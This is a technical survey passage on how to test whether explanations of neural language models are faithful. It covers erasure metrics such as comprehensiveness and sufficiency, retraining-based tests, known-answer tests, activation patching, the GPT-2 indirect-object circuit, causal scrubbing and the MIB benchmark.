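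Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. That seems too strict if faithfulness means accurately representing what produced the output. Fine-tuning changed the model, which may now rely less on a passage whose content it has learned. In that case, the low score correctly measures the passage's influence, and the only mistake would be to read it as showing that the passage does not support the answer. The two football sentences raise the same problem, but here the second copy of the evidence is in the model's parameters, so editing the prompt cannot remove it.

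Their other criticism, that removal-based measures tend to favour removal-based methods, applies more directly to AT2, although they did not test it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted AT2 to the effects of random removals and then graded it partly on how well it predicted such effects. The evaluation used new examples, so the good scores show that the coefficients generalise, but they cannot show that removal was the right measure of what the model used.

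## Testing any method that ranks input words

Attention is one of several ways to rank the words of a text by importance. Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and LIME also produce rankings, and these often conflict for the same model and text. Most tests need only the ranking and a model the tester can run, so they work for any of these methods. It makes sense to start with the quickest test, because it can rule out a method before anyone spends time on the other tests.

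### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes a test that takes little compute. A trained model's behaviour depends on its learned weights, so a faithful explanation must depend on them too. The tester replaces these weights with random numbers, for example one layer at a time from the output downwards, and recomputes the explanation for the same input. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot reflect much of what the model learned.

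Adebayo and colleagues tried this on image classifiers, and some popular methods failed. Plain gradients passed, but a variant called guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture after they randomised the upper layers. Its pictures trace the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector would, so they look convincing whatever the model is doing. For text, a comparable failure would be a method that highlights the adjectives in every film review. Readers would probably find its heat maps sensible, even though they would be the same for any model.

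Passing this test shows very little. The reverse of a perfect ranking puts the least important word first, yet it passes because it changes with the model's weights exactly as much as the perfect ranking does. Attention would also pass in case A of the two-word model, because new random parameters would change the attention weights, even though its heat map highlights the wrong word.

A partial failure is also hard to interpret. If the tester randomises everything except the word vectors, gradient × input may still rank a word with a very long vector near the top, because the vector is part of the score. The tester has to decide how much similarity to tolerate between the rankings before and after randomisation.

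### Removing the selected words, or keeping only them

A method that survives can go on to an erasure test, which takes two extra runs of the model per text. DeYoung and colleagues (2020) proposed two measures that are now in wide use. The tester selects the top words in the ranking, perhaps the top 20%. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score for its chosen label when one removes these words. Sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only these words. For a text $X$, selected words $R$ and the label $\hat y$ that the model chose for the full text,

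$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat y \mid X) - p(\hat y \mid X \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\hat y \mid X) - p(\hat y \mid R)$$

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The table gives two invented examples.

| Text | Full score | Without the words | With only the words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in one place | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
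| Two redundant phrases | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In the first text, the model loses most of its confidence in the label when the selected words are removed, and keeps most of it when given only those words. The explanation scores well on both measures.

The second text is a review with one damning phrase at the start and another at the end, and either is enough for the model to call the review negative. The explanation selects only the first. It does almost perfectly on sufficiency because that phrase supports the label by itself. It looks almost worthless on comprehensiveness because removing the phrase leaves the second one in place, so the model's score for the negative label hardly drops. Both results are correct, since sufficiency tests whether the phrase is enough for the label and comprehensiveness tests whether the label depends on it.

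If the explanation listed both phrases, removing them together might lower the score to 0.35, which would raise comprehensiveness to 0.55 but barely change sufficiency. Omitting duplicate evidence from an explanation therefore lowers comprehensiveness but has too little effect on sufficiency to reveal the omission. A tester can recognise this pattern by comparing both numbers for the same text, but averaging over a whole dataset hides it.

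Sufficiency scores can be confusing because papers differ on whether higher is better. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) defines sufficiency as 1 minus the drop, so the 0.20 in the first row would become 0.80 and a higher score would be better. It also rescales both measures using the model's score for a blank input. If the blank input scores 0.30, the text contributes 0.60 of the full score of 0.90. The drop of 0.55 is then 92% of that contribution, and the selected words alone keep 67% of it. Rescaling makes it easier to compare models whose blank-input scores differ.

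Scores also depend on how many words are selected. A common practice is to average over several lengths, such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text. Zhao and Aletras found that scores generally improved as explanations got longer, as expected, since a longer selection contains more of the text. But the two measures also tended to become worse at telling real explanations from random selections, because a long random selection contains plenty of evidence too. A high score for a long explanation is therefore weak support for its faithfulness unless a random selection of the same length does clearly worse.

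### When removal produces strange texts

Both measures run the model on texts that nobody would write. One of Zhao and Aletras's examples is a 15-word film review that ends "to bludgeon myself unconscious". Keeping the top-ranked 20% leaves three isolated words. The words chosen by gradient × input get a sufficiency of 0.743 (higher is better), and a random selection gets 0.787. The random words may have carried more of the evidence by luck, or the model's response to three isolated words may be a poor indication of how it processed the sentence.

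Comprehensiveness has the same weakness, since the model's score can fall just because the remaining text is strange. A simple control is to remove the same number of random words. If removing the selected words causes a drop of 0.55 and removing random words causes a drop of 0.30, the choice of words accounts for only 0.25. The control is imperfect, because a sentence missing its nouns and verbs may be stranger than one missing random words.

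Researchers have proposed three remedies, which differ greatly in cost.

The cheapest is soft erasure, which Zhao and Aletras designed to remove words only in part. It sets a random selection of the numbers in each word's vector to zero. If the method under test gives a word an importance of $a_i$, between 0 and 1, each number in the vector survives with probability

$$q_i = \begin{cases} 1 - a_i & \text{for comprehensiveness} \\ a_i & \text{for sufficiency} \end{cases}$$

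A word with an importance of 0.8 and a vector of 100 numbers loses about 80 of them in the first case and about 20 in the second. The test includes every word, so the tester does not have to choose how many to include.

To test whether this was an improvement, Zhao and Aletras paired each real explanation with a random one and counted how often each measure scored the real one higher. Averaged over five methods and four datasets, the rate rose from 39% to 53% for comprehensiveness and from 35% to 46% for sufficiency. These rates are low, since choosing at random would give 50%. Ties count as failures, however, so a rate below 50% does not mean that a measure scores random explanations higher more often than real ones. The comparison also assumes that real explanations are more faithful than random ones, which is not always true. Serrano found a language model for which two gradient methods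 did no better than a random order at finding the words that mattered.

Soft erasure also depends on the scale of the importance scores, not just their order. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but erases twice as much. In one of Zhao and Aletras's examples, integrated gradients spread importance almost evenly over a news article. Ordinary comprehensiveness scored this explanation about the same as a random one (0.186 against 0.194), while soft comprehensiveness scored them 0.997 and 0.003. Since integrated gradients hardly distinguished between the words, that large gap may mostly reflect how much each explanation erased in total. It is also unclear whether a vector with most of its numbers missing is closer to the model's training data than a missing word is.

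### Retraining after removal

Another remedy is to let a model get used to the gaps. Hooker and colleagues (2019) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", for image classifiers. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

1. Train a model and use the method under test to rank the words of every text in the dataset.
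2. Replace the top 10% of words in each text with a mask token, a placeholder with no meaning of its own.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on, up to 90%.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen words and compare.

The new models have seen mask tokens throughout training, so a fall in performance is more likely to come from lost information. If performance falls further than it does with random masking, the method found words that carry information about the label.

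Redundant words can also make a faithful method appear to fail. In the text "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful method might rank only "great" highly. After "great" is masked, the new model can learn from "liked" instead, so performance stays high. Madsen and colleagues propose Recursive ROAR, which ranks the words again after each round using the newly trained model, so that "liked" can be masked in a later round. They tested both versions on an artificial problem with 16 features, only four of which carried information, all of it redundant. Recursive ROAR correctly removed the informative features first, and the original version did worse.

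Madsen and colleagues tested four methods on recurrent classifiers and on RoBERTa, a Transformer. They summarise each result as a percentage, where 0 means the method did no better than random masking and 100 means the first round of masking removed everything useful. The table shows some of the results. RoBERTa has no figure for attention because there is no agreed way to turn its many attention heads into one ranking.

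| Dataset and model | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, recurrent | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Diabetes, recurrent | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| SNLI, recurrent | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI 3, RoBERTa | – | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No method did best in every test. On SNLI, integrated gradients did worse than random masking for the recurrent model but better than every other method for RoBERTa. A method that did well on someone else's model may therefore do poorly on a developer's own. Integrated gradients also needs about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, which these results rarely justify.

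Attention was among the best methods for the recurrent models on every dataset except SST. Madsen and colleagues note that this contradicts much earlier work, including the weak correlations Jain and Wallace found. They discount those correlations because gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth, as Jain and Wallace conceded. But the two kinds of test also measure different things, since a method can beat random masking by finding words that are useful for the task without ranking them by how much one particular model used them.

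The main drawback of retraining is that it tests a method on a type of model, not on the model whose decision someone wants explained. In Recursive ROAR, every ranking after the first explains a retrained model rather than the original. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since nine levels of masking with five random starts require 45 training runs for each method on each dataset. Madsen and colleagues consider the procedure impractical for methods that need heavy computation on every text, and difficult for large language models.

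Masking can also leak the label. If a method masks "bad" in the negative reviews, where it supported the label, and leaves it in the positive ones, the new model can learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive, so its performance stays high or rises. According to Madsen and colleagues, leakage can make a method appear less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

### Training the model on masked texts

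The most demanding remedy is to build the model so that inputs with missing words are never unfamiliar to it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. Training replaces each token with a mask token with probability $t$, which varies from 0 (no masking) to 1 (everything masked), and the model has to restore the original text. The model is therefore trained on texts with every proportion of words missing.

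The company's definition of faithfulness requires both agreement and validity. Agreement means that the importance scores predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance. Validity means that the interventions are of a kind used in the model's training. Deleting words fails on validity if the model was trained only on complete texts, so the result could be wrong even when the scores match the measured effects perfectly. An ordinary comprehensiveness score does not distinguish poor agreement from invalid interventions.

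Validity alone does not guarantee a good ranking. Steerling-8B scores a token by how much the output changes when a mask replaces it, so its scores match the effects of masking single tokens by definition. Testing them requires masking several tokens together. In the review with two damning phrases, masking either phrase might lower the output by only 0.02. Adding these effects predicts a drop of 0.04 for masking both, but the actual drop might be 0.55. The scores would then fail on agreement even though every masked text is familiar to the model.

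A model that has learned to fill gaps may also predict the missing word. If one masks "waste" in "what a waste of time", the model could probably infer something close to it. The output might then change little because the word was predictable, even if the decision depended on its meaning.

The remedy can be used on an existing model only if its owner is willing to train it further. Guide Labs reports that it trained its own model, Steerling-8B, on 1.2 trillion tokens, followed by another 150 billion in a second stage. It also reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Someone who has to test an explanation of a model they cannot retrain is left with ordinary or soft erasure and a comparison with random words.

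### Words that opposed the decision

A method can rank an influential word highly and still mislead readers about the direction of its influence. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and the method ranks "good" highest. Removing "good" raises that probability to 0.95, so the word influenced the output but counted against the label. A heat map that presents "good" as a reason for the label is wrong.

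Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check for this. For each text, they take the item $x^*$ whose importance score $w(x^*)$ is largest in absolute value, remove it, and calculate the change in the model's score for its chosen label:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

If $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs, the explanation violates the test. For "good", attention gives a positive weight but $\Delta C$ is −0.05, which is a violation. To reduce the effect of strange inputs, Liu and colleagues average the results over three ways of removing an item: deleting it, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with a mask.

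The table gives the share of violations for attention and for three variants that combine it with its gradient. Serrano and Smith used the last variant, the product, as a ranking. In VQA 2.0, models answer questions about images, so the items are image regions.

| Importance score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
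| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Attention weights are never negative, so a violation always occurs when the top item opposed the label. Multiplying the weights by the sign of the gradient keeps the same top item but allows its score to be negative, which prevents up to about half of the violations. Multiplying by the size of the gradient leaves the sign unchanged but often changes the top item, which also reduces violations. Multiplying by the gradient itself combines both effects and nearly eliminates violations on these datasets. In deeper networks, however, almost every method had more violations.

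The usual measures don't detect this. Liu and colleagues compared explanations that violated the test with those that did not, and found very similar sufficiency scores. On two of the image models, attention had violations in about 40% of cases but still scored well on sufficiency. Such measures average over many items, and lower-ranked items often have the right sign, which hides an error among the top-ranked ones. Zhao and Aletras's version of comprehensiveness also hides such errors because it counts any rise in the label's score as zero, so a word that opposed the decision gets the same comprehensiveness as one that had no effect.

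The violation test covers only the top item, and it counts a change of 0.001 the same as a change of 0.3. When evidence is redundant, removing one item may have almost no effect, and the direction of a tiny change may be mostly noise, so some of the 40% could be harmless. Reporting the size of the changes along with the share of violations would be more informative.

### Texts where the answer is known

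Erasure can't show whether removing words is the right way to measure their importance. A known-answer test avoids this problem by using texts in which only certain words indicate what the model should write. In the fourth chapter of her dissertation, Serrano examines these tests using sentences like "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes". The first verb must be singular to agree with "niece", and "senators" is a distraction. If a model reliably chooses "hasn't" over "haven't" in such sentences, it must be using the words that show the subject is singular. A good ranking should put at least one of these words near the top.

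Serrano tested two methods on three language models with 7 billion parameters each. One method ranks tokens by the norm (overall size) of the gradient, and the other by gradient × input. She applied both to the difference between the probabilities of the two verb forms, so that the ranking would explain the choice of singular or plural rather than the choice of verb. She scored each ranking by the share of the preceding tokens she had to check, starting from the top, before reaching the first piece of real evidence, so a lower score is better.

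The result needs a comparison with a random order. If $n$ tokens come before the verb and $k$ of them are evidence, a random order reaches the first piece of evidence after an average of

$$\frac{n+1}{k+1}$$

tokens. With seven tokens and one piece of evidence, that is four tokens, or a share of 0.57. With 20 tokens and four pieces of evidence it is 4.2 tokens, a share of only 0.21. A low share is therefore not an achievement in itself.

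The first three rows of the table use sentences from BLiMP, a collection of artificial sentences for testing grammar. The other rows use texts that each model generated itself.

| Test and model | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, Llama 2 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| BLiMP, Mistral | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BLiMP, OLMo | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Natural sentences, Llama 2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
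| Natural sentences, Mistral | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Natural sentences, OLMo | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Facts about books, Llama 2 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Facts about books, Mistral | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Facts about books, OLMo | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

On BLiMP, the gradient norm was moderately useful for Llama 2 and Mistral, while gradient × input was close to random. For OLMo, neither method was convincingly better than random. The order was reversed in the invented two-word model, where gradient × input was right in both cases and the plain gradient was wrong in one, so success on a toy example is a poor guide to real models. Both methods depend on the model's weights and would very likely pass a randomisation check, which is further evidence that passing it proves little.

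BLiMP sentences are odd, and the models had high perplexity on them, at 176 for Llama 2, 515 for OLMo and 946 for Mistral. Serrano suspected that this could distort the comparison, so she had each model write more natural sentences with the same kind of distraction, then marked the evidence by hand in at least 100 sentences per model. Perplexity fell to between 26 and 43. She still recommended the gradient norm for Llama 2 and Mistral, and neither method for OLMo. But for Llama 2, gradient × input went from no better than random to almost level with the gradient norm, so the choice between the two hardly matters on natural sentences.

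The kind of evidence made a bigger difference. Serrano had the models write sentences that name a book and its main character, such as *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and Dorothy, and kept those in which the character was correct. To produce the right name, a model must almost certainly have used part of the title. On these sentences, both methods did worse than choosing words at random for Llama 2 and Mistral, even though the gradient norm had been the better choice for grammar. Doing better on a grammar test therefore doesn't show that a method can find the words a model uses to produce factual answers.

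Serrano checked whether longer texts were responsible, since the text before the name averaged 18 to 28 tokens, compared with roughly 7 to 11 in the grammar tests. She split each set into its shorter and longer halves, and in almost every case the methods were still no better than random. In the grammar tests she explained the choice between two verb forms, but in the book test she explained the name alone, without comparing it with another name. This difference, rather than the move from grammar to facts, may account for part of the change. The book sets are also small, and one contains only 38 sentences.

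Known-answer tests also have limits. A model can guess a verb form correctly because there are only two, so one correct form does not prove that the model used the evidence. A character's name is much harder to guess. Serrano's measure also stops at the first piece of evidence, so it does not test the rest of the ranking. In their study of retraining, Madsen and colleagues discuss a variant in which researchers plant an artificial clue in real texts and check whether a method finds it. They consider this the most valid of the earlier approaches, but warn that a model may behave very differently on texts with a planted clue, so the result may not apply to ordinary texts.

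### Predicting what the model will do next

If an explanation captures how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's decisions on new inputs. This test is the hardest to set up because it needs new inputs, someone to make predictions, and a way to separate the effect of the explanation from what the predictor already knew. It also works for explanations in prose, which don't rank words and so can't be tested by erasing the top-ranked ones.

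Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested explanations of three programs that play Crafter, a survival game. They trained one program to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. The explanations answered questions such as why a program crafted a pickaxe and not a sword. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions of the form "after this change to the game, the program will do that". The researchers then made each change, ran the program, and counted how many predictions came true.

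Across 41 scenarios, the best existing method scored 0.20. A language model that wrote explanations without tools for examining the program scored 0.14. Another automatic measure rated that model's explanations 0.99 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance, so an explanation can read very well and be almost useless for prediction. Kim and colleagues' own method, FAX, scored 0.46. It drafts an explanation, splits it into separate claims, tests doubtful ones by changing the game and observing the program, and drops those that fail. A version that reviewed and rewrote its draft without these tests scored 0.18, so the improvement came from the tests.

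FAX has an advantage in this comparison, as AT2 did in its own evaluation, because it checks its claims by editing the game and the evaluation also edits the game. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not give any rival the same number of extra queries to the program. Each explanation leads to its own set of predictions, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face an easier test. No people took part, so the experiment does not show that the explanations would help a person.

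A second experiment shows why the predictor's prior knowledge matters. On three well-known datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a prediction was correct if it gave the direction in which the classifier's output changed, so random guessing would score 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74, better than FAX at 0.70. It had not examined the classifiers, but it could guess, for example, that more prior crimes would raise the predicted risk of reoffending. When Kim and colleagues removed that feature from the reoffending data and retrained the classifier, the language model's score on that dataset fell from 0.78 to 0.54. A test of this kind therefore needs a baseline in which the predictor sees no explanation, and preferably a model that behaves unexpectedly.

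A tester could show someone a heat map of the ranked words, edit the text, and ask them to predict the model's new output. But a ranking gives little information about the effect of most edits. It implies that removing the top-ranked word will matter more than removing the tenth, but not what will happen if "joy" replaces "waste". Kim and colleagues attribute the low score of one method, a dashboard of raw charts and numbers, partly to this lack of information. If people predict poorly from a heat map, the map may be wrong about the model, or it may be correct but contain too little information to support the predictions.

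## Testing single parts and whole circuits in language models

A ranking of input words does not show how a model combined them, so researchers look inside the model to find out. If they claim that one part, such as an attention head, matters to the output, they need a component test. If they claim that a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections, carries out a whole behaviour, they need something close to a whole-decision test.

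### Patching one part

The usual tool for testing a single part is activation patching, which replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different input. Take GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and two prompts:

- **Original:** "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- **Counterpart:** "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

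The original should continue with "Mary" and the counterpart with "John". The output measure is the logit difference $d$, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With invented numbers, the test runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt. Suppose $d$ is 3.5, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John".
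2. Run it on the counterpart and store every activation. Suppose $d$ is −3.5.
3. Run the original again, but replace the output of one head with its stored value and let the later layers respond. Suppose $d$ is now 1.4.
4. Divide the change by the largest change one would expect:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{patched}}}{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{counterpart}}} = \frac{3.5 - 1.4}{3.5 - (-3.5)} = 0.30$$

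An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the output, and an effect of 1 means patching this one head moved the output fully to the counterpart's. A negative effect means the head had been reducing the model's preference for "Mary".

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that an advantage of this kind of replacement is that the part only takes values it would really have on some input. Patching therefore causes less trouble with unfamiliar inputs than deleting words does, although the later layers still receive an unusual mixture of two prompts.

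An effect of 0.30 shows that the head affects the choice between the two names, but not how. It might copy "Mary" to the output, suppress "John", or pass on the fact that one name occurs twice. The choice of counterpart prompt also limits what the test can find. A name should come next in both prompts, so a head that recognises this does the same thing in both, and patching it has no effect.

Finding out what a head does takes other experiments. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small and found three late heads that strongly favoured the correct name and placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on it. They suspected that these heads copy whatever they attend to, and called them "name mover heads". To check whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended fully to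 a given name. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The direction of the patch also affects the result. Suppose either of two heads is enough to supply "Mary". Patching a counterpart activation into one of them during the original run changes nothing, because the other still works. Patching either head's original activation into the counterpart run restores the answer, so each head is credited with the whole effect. If the model needs both heads, patching either one in the original run destroys the answer, while restoring only one in the counterpart run has no effect.

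Patching every connection in turn also takes many runs, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that this scales poorly with model size. Attribution patching is a substitute that takes less computation. It estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the gradient at each activation by the difference between the activation's two values. Like other gradient methods, it can go wrong when the output is flat near the original value but changes further away.

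### When other parts take over

Wang and colleagues found the name mover heads with path patching, a more selective form of patching. It changes what one head sends directly to the output while the other attention heads keep their original values. By this measure, the name movers had the largest positive effects on the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers at once and let the rest of the model respond. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers called the eight most influential of these "backup name mover heads". Before the knockout, only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, and one of the others had mostly attended to and copied the wrong name. The researchers suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so trains the model to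 work without them.

The same three heads therefore look essential in one test and nearly irrelevant in the other. Path patching measures what a head contributed on the original run, while a knockout measures how much worse the model does without it, after the other parts have adjusted. So a small knockout effect is poor evidence that a part did nothing. Rescaling attention weights after an erasure raised a similar problem in classifiers, but a part's importance can be harder to detect in a language model because whole heads change their behaviour.

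### A circuit for choosing between two names

The name movers belong to a larger circuit of 26 heads, which Wang and colleagues offered as an explanation of the whole task. According to them, the model identifies the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and pass on the position of its first occurrence. At the end of the prompt, other heads use this information to shift the name movers' attention from "John" to "Mary", which the name movers then copy.

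To test the circuit, the researchers knocked out every head outside it, and also the circuit's own heads at word positions where they have no role. They replaced each output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The averages keep the grammar of the sentence but lose the information about which name is repeated. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference for the full model and $F(C)$ the average when only the circuit works normally. The circuit then has to meet three criteria:

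| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$ | 3.10 against 3.56, or 87% |
| Completeness | $F(C \setminus K)$ stays close to $F(M \setminus K)$ for every set $K$ of the circuit's heads | Largest gap found: 3.09 |
| Minimality | Every head makes a clear difference once some set of other heads is gone | At least 1% of 3.56 for every head |

A completeness test is needed because models can be redundant. If a model runs two identical circuits and needs only one, either circuit is perfectly faithful, just as one of two damning phrases can pass a sufficiency test. Removing one circuit's heads from both that circuit and the model leaves nothing in the circuit, but the model still gives the right answer using the other one. This difference shows that the explanation left something out.

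With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets to remove, so the researchers could try only some of them. The circuit passed the easier versions of the completeness test, with only small gaps when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads such as the name movers. It failed the hardest version, in which a search chose heads one at a time to widen the gap. That search found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference. Most of the sets it found mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning.

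The 87% figure is less impressive than it looks. A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that make the correct name less likely was at least as faithful. Completeness tests with random sets or whole classes of heads exposed gaps in this smaller circuit much more easily than in the full one, but the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both. The researchers also left the model's feed-forward layers (the processing blocks between attention layers) fully working, and the model can't do the task if all of these layers except the first are knocked out. The result therefore describes how attention heads divide the work, but it relies on feed-forward layers that remain unexplained.

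The explanation did support a prediction about new inputs. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra mention of "John" in the same place lowered it to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, and that the heads responded to the second "Mary" in ways their analysis does not cover.

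### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

A faithfulness test shows where the computation happens but not what the parts compute, so the score doesn't depend on the labels researchers give the heads. If they had described the name movers as detectors of shopping trips, the circuit would still have scored 87%, because the test doesn't change the circuit's own activations.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests both single parts and whole circuits. It treats a hypothesis about a mechanism as a list of activations that one can swap without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose the hypothesis is that certain heads pass on only the position of the first "John". The model should then do just as well when those heads' output comes from another sentence with different names, provided the repeated name first appears in the same position. If the model does much worse after the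 swap, those heads were passing on something else that matters.

Wang and colleagues ran a small version of this check. They compared the damage from each swap with the damage from patching the heads that receive the information. Activations from sentences with different names but the same position did less than 8% as much damage, while those from sentences in which the position signal had changed did at least 88% as much. This is good evidence that the heads pass on the name's position rather than the name itself.

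Causal scrubbing tests all parts of a hypothesis together. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as a way to evaluate claims about what information is at each part of a model and how the model combines it. They tested it on a small language model that continues repeated patterns and a model that decides whether a sequence of parentheses balances. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) write in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the method is often impractical because it follows every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

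The test's strictness also depends on how many activation swaps the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is that every detail of every activation matters, it allows none, so the test changes nothing and the hypothesis passes. A good result is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis allowed many swaps.

### How the score depends on the test

The 87% for the indirect-object circuit comes from one of many reasonable tests. Miller and colleagues list six choices that a tester has to make, including whether to knock out whole heads or single connections, what to put in their place, and at which word positions. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same set of choices. They then tested the circuit again with different choices:

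| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Knock out connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Knock out at every word position, not just those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement values | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular word positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model's did. This is no better than a score of 87%, because the circuit still does not reproduce the model's behaviour.

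A circuit's score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average near 100% while imitating the model badly on most prompts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

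Some of this disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Patching in an activation from another input leaves this information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing the activation with zeros destroys the information and makes the connection essential. An earlier study had used the circuit defined by zeroing as the correct answer when scoring three methods that work by patching, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When the correct circuit was defined by patching instead, all three were perfect.

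Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is correct only relative to a set of prompts and a way of knocking parts out. That seems right for deciding which parts belong in a circuit, but it doesn't justify every difference in scores. The size of the sample used for averaging has nothing to do with the task, so a score that depends on it is unstable.

Later work has addressed some of these problems. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, criticise automatic methods for assuming that a circuit is the same at every word position. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* replaces informal judgments with statistical tests of published circuits. Removing 20% of the connections from two of these circuits hardly affected how well they approximated the model, so those circuits contained many unnecessary connections.

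### A shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) fixes many of these choices in advance so that researchers can compare methods. Its four tasks are the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Every prompt has a fixed counterpart, and the final test set is private. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

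For a circuit $C$ in a network $N$, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part knocked out. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes, so they defined two scores. Each covers ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One score is the area under the curve of $f$ against size, which rewards methods for finding parts that help with the task. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards methods for finding circuits that behave like the model, including parts that make it worse at the task. The heads that work against the correct name in GPT-2 small show the difference. Leaving them out of a circuit raises the first score, but can spoil the second by pushing $f$ above 1.

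The table gives the distance from the model's behaviour (lower is better) for several ways of choosing connections. The last column comes from a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. In that column, 1 means a method ranks every true connection above every false one, and 0.5 is chance level.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Llama-3.1, hard science questions | Known circuit |
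|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of whole parts | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

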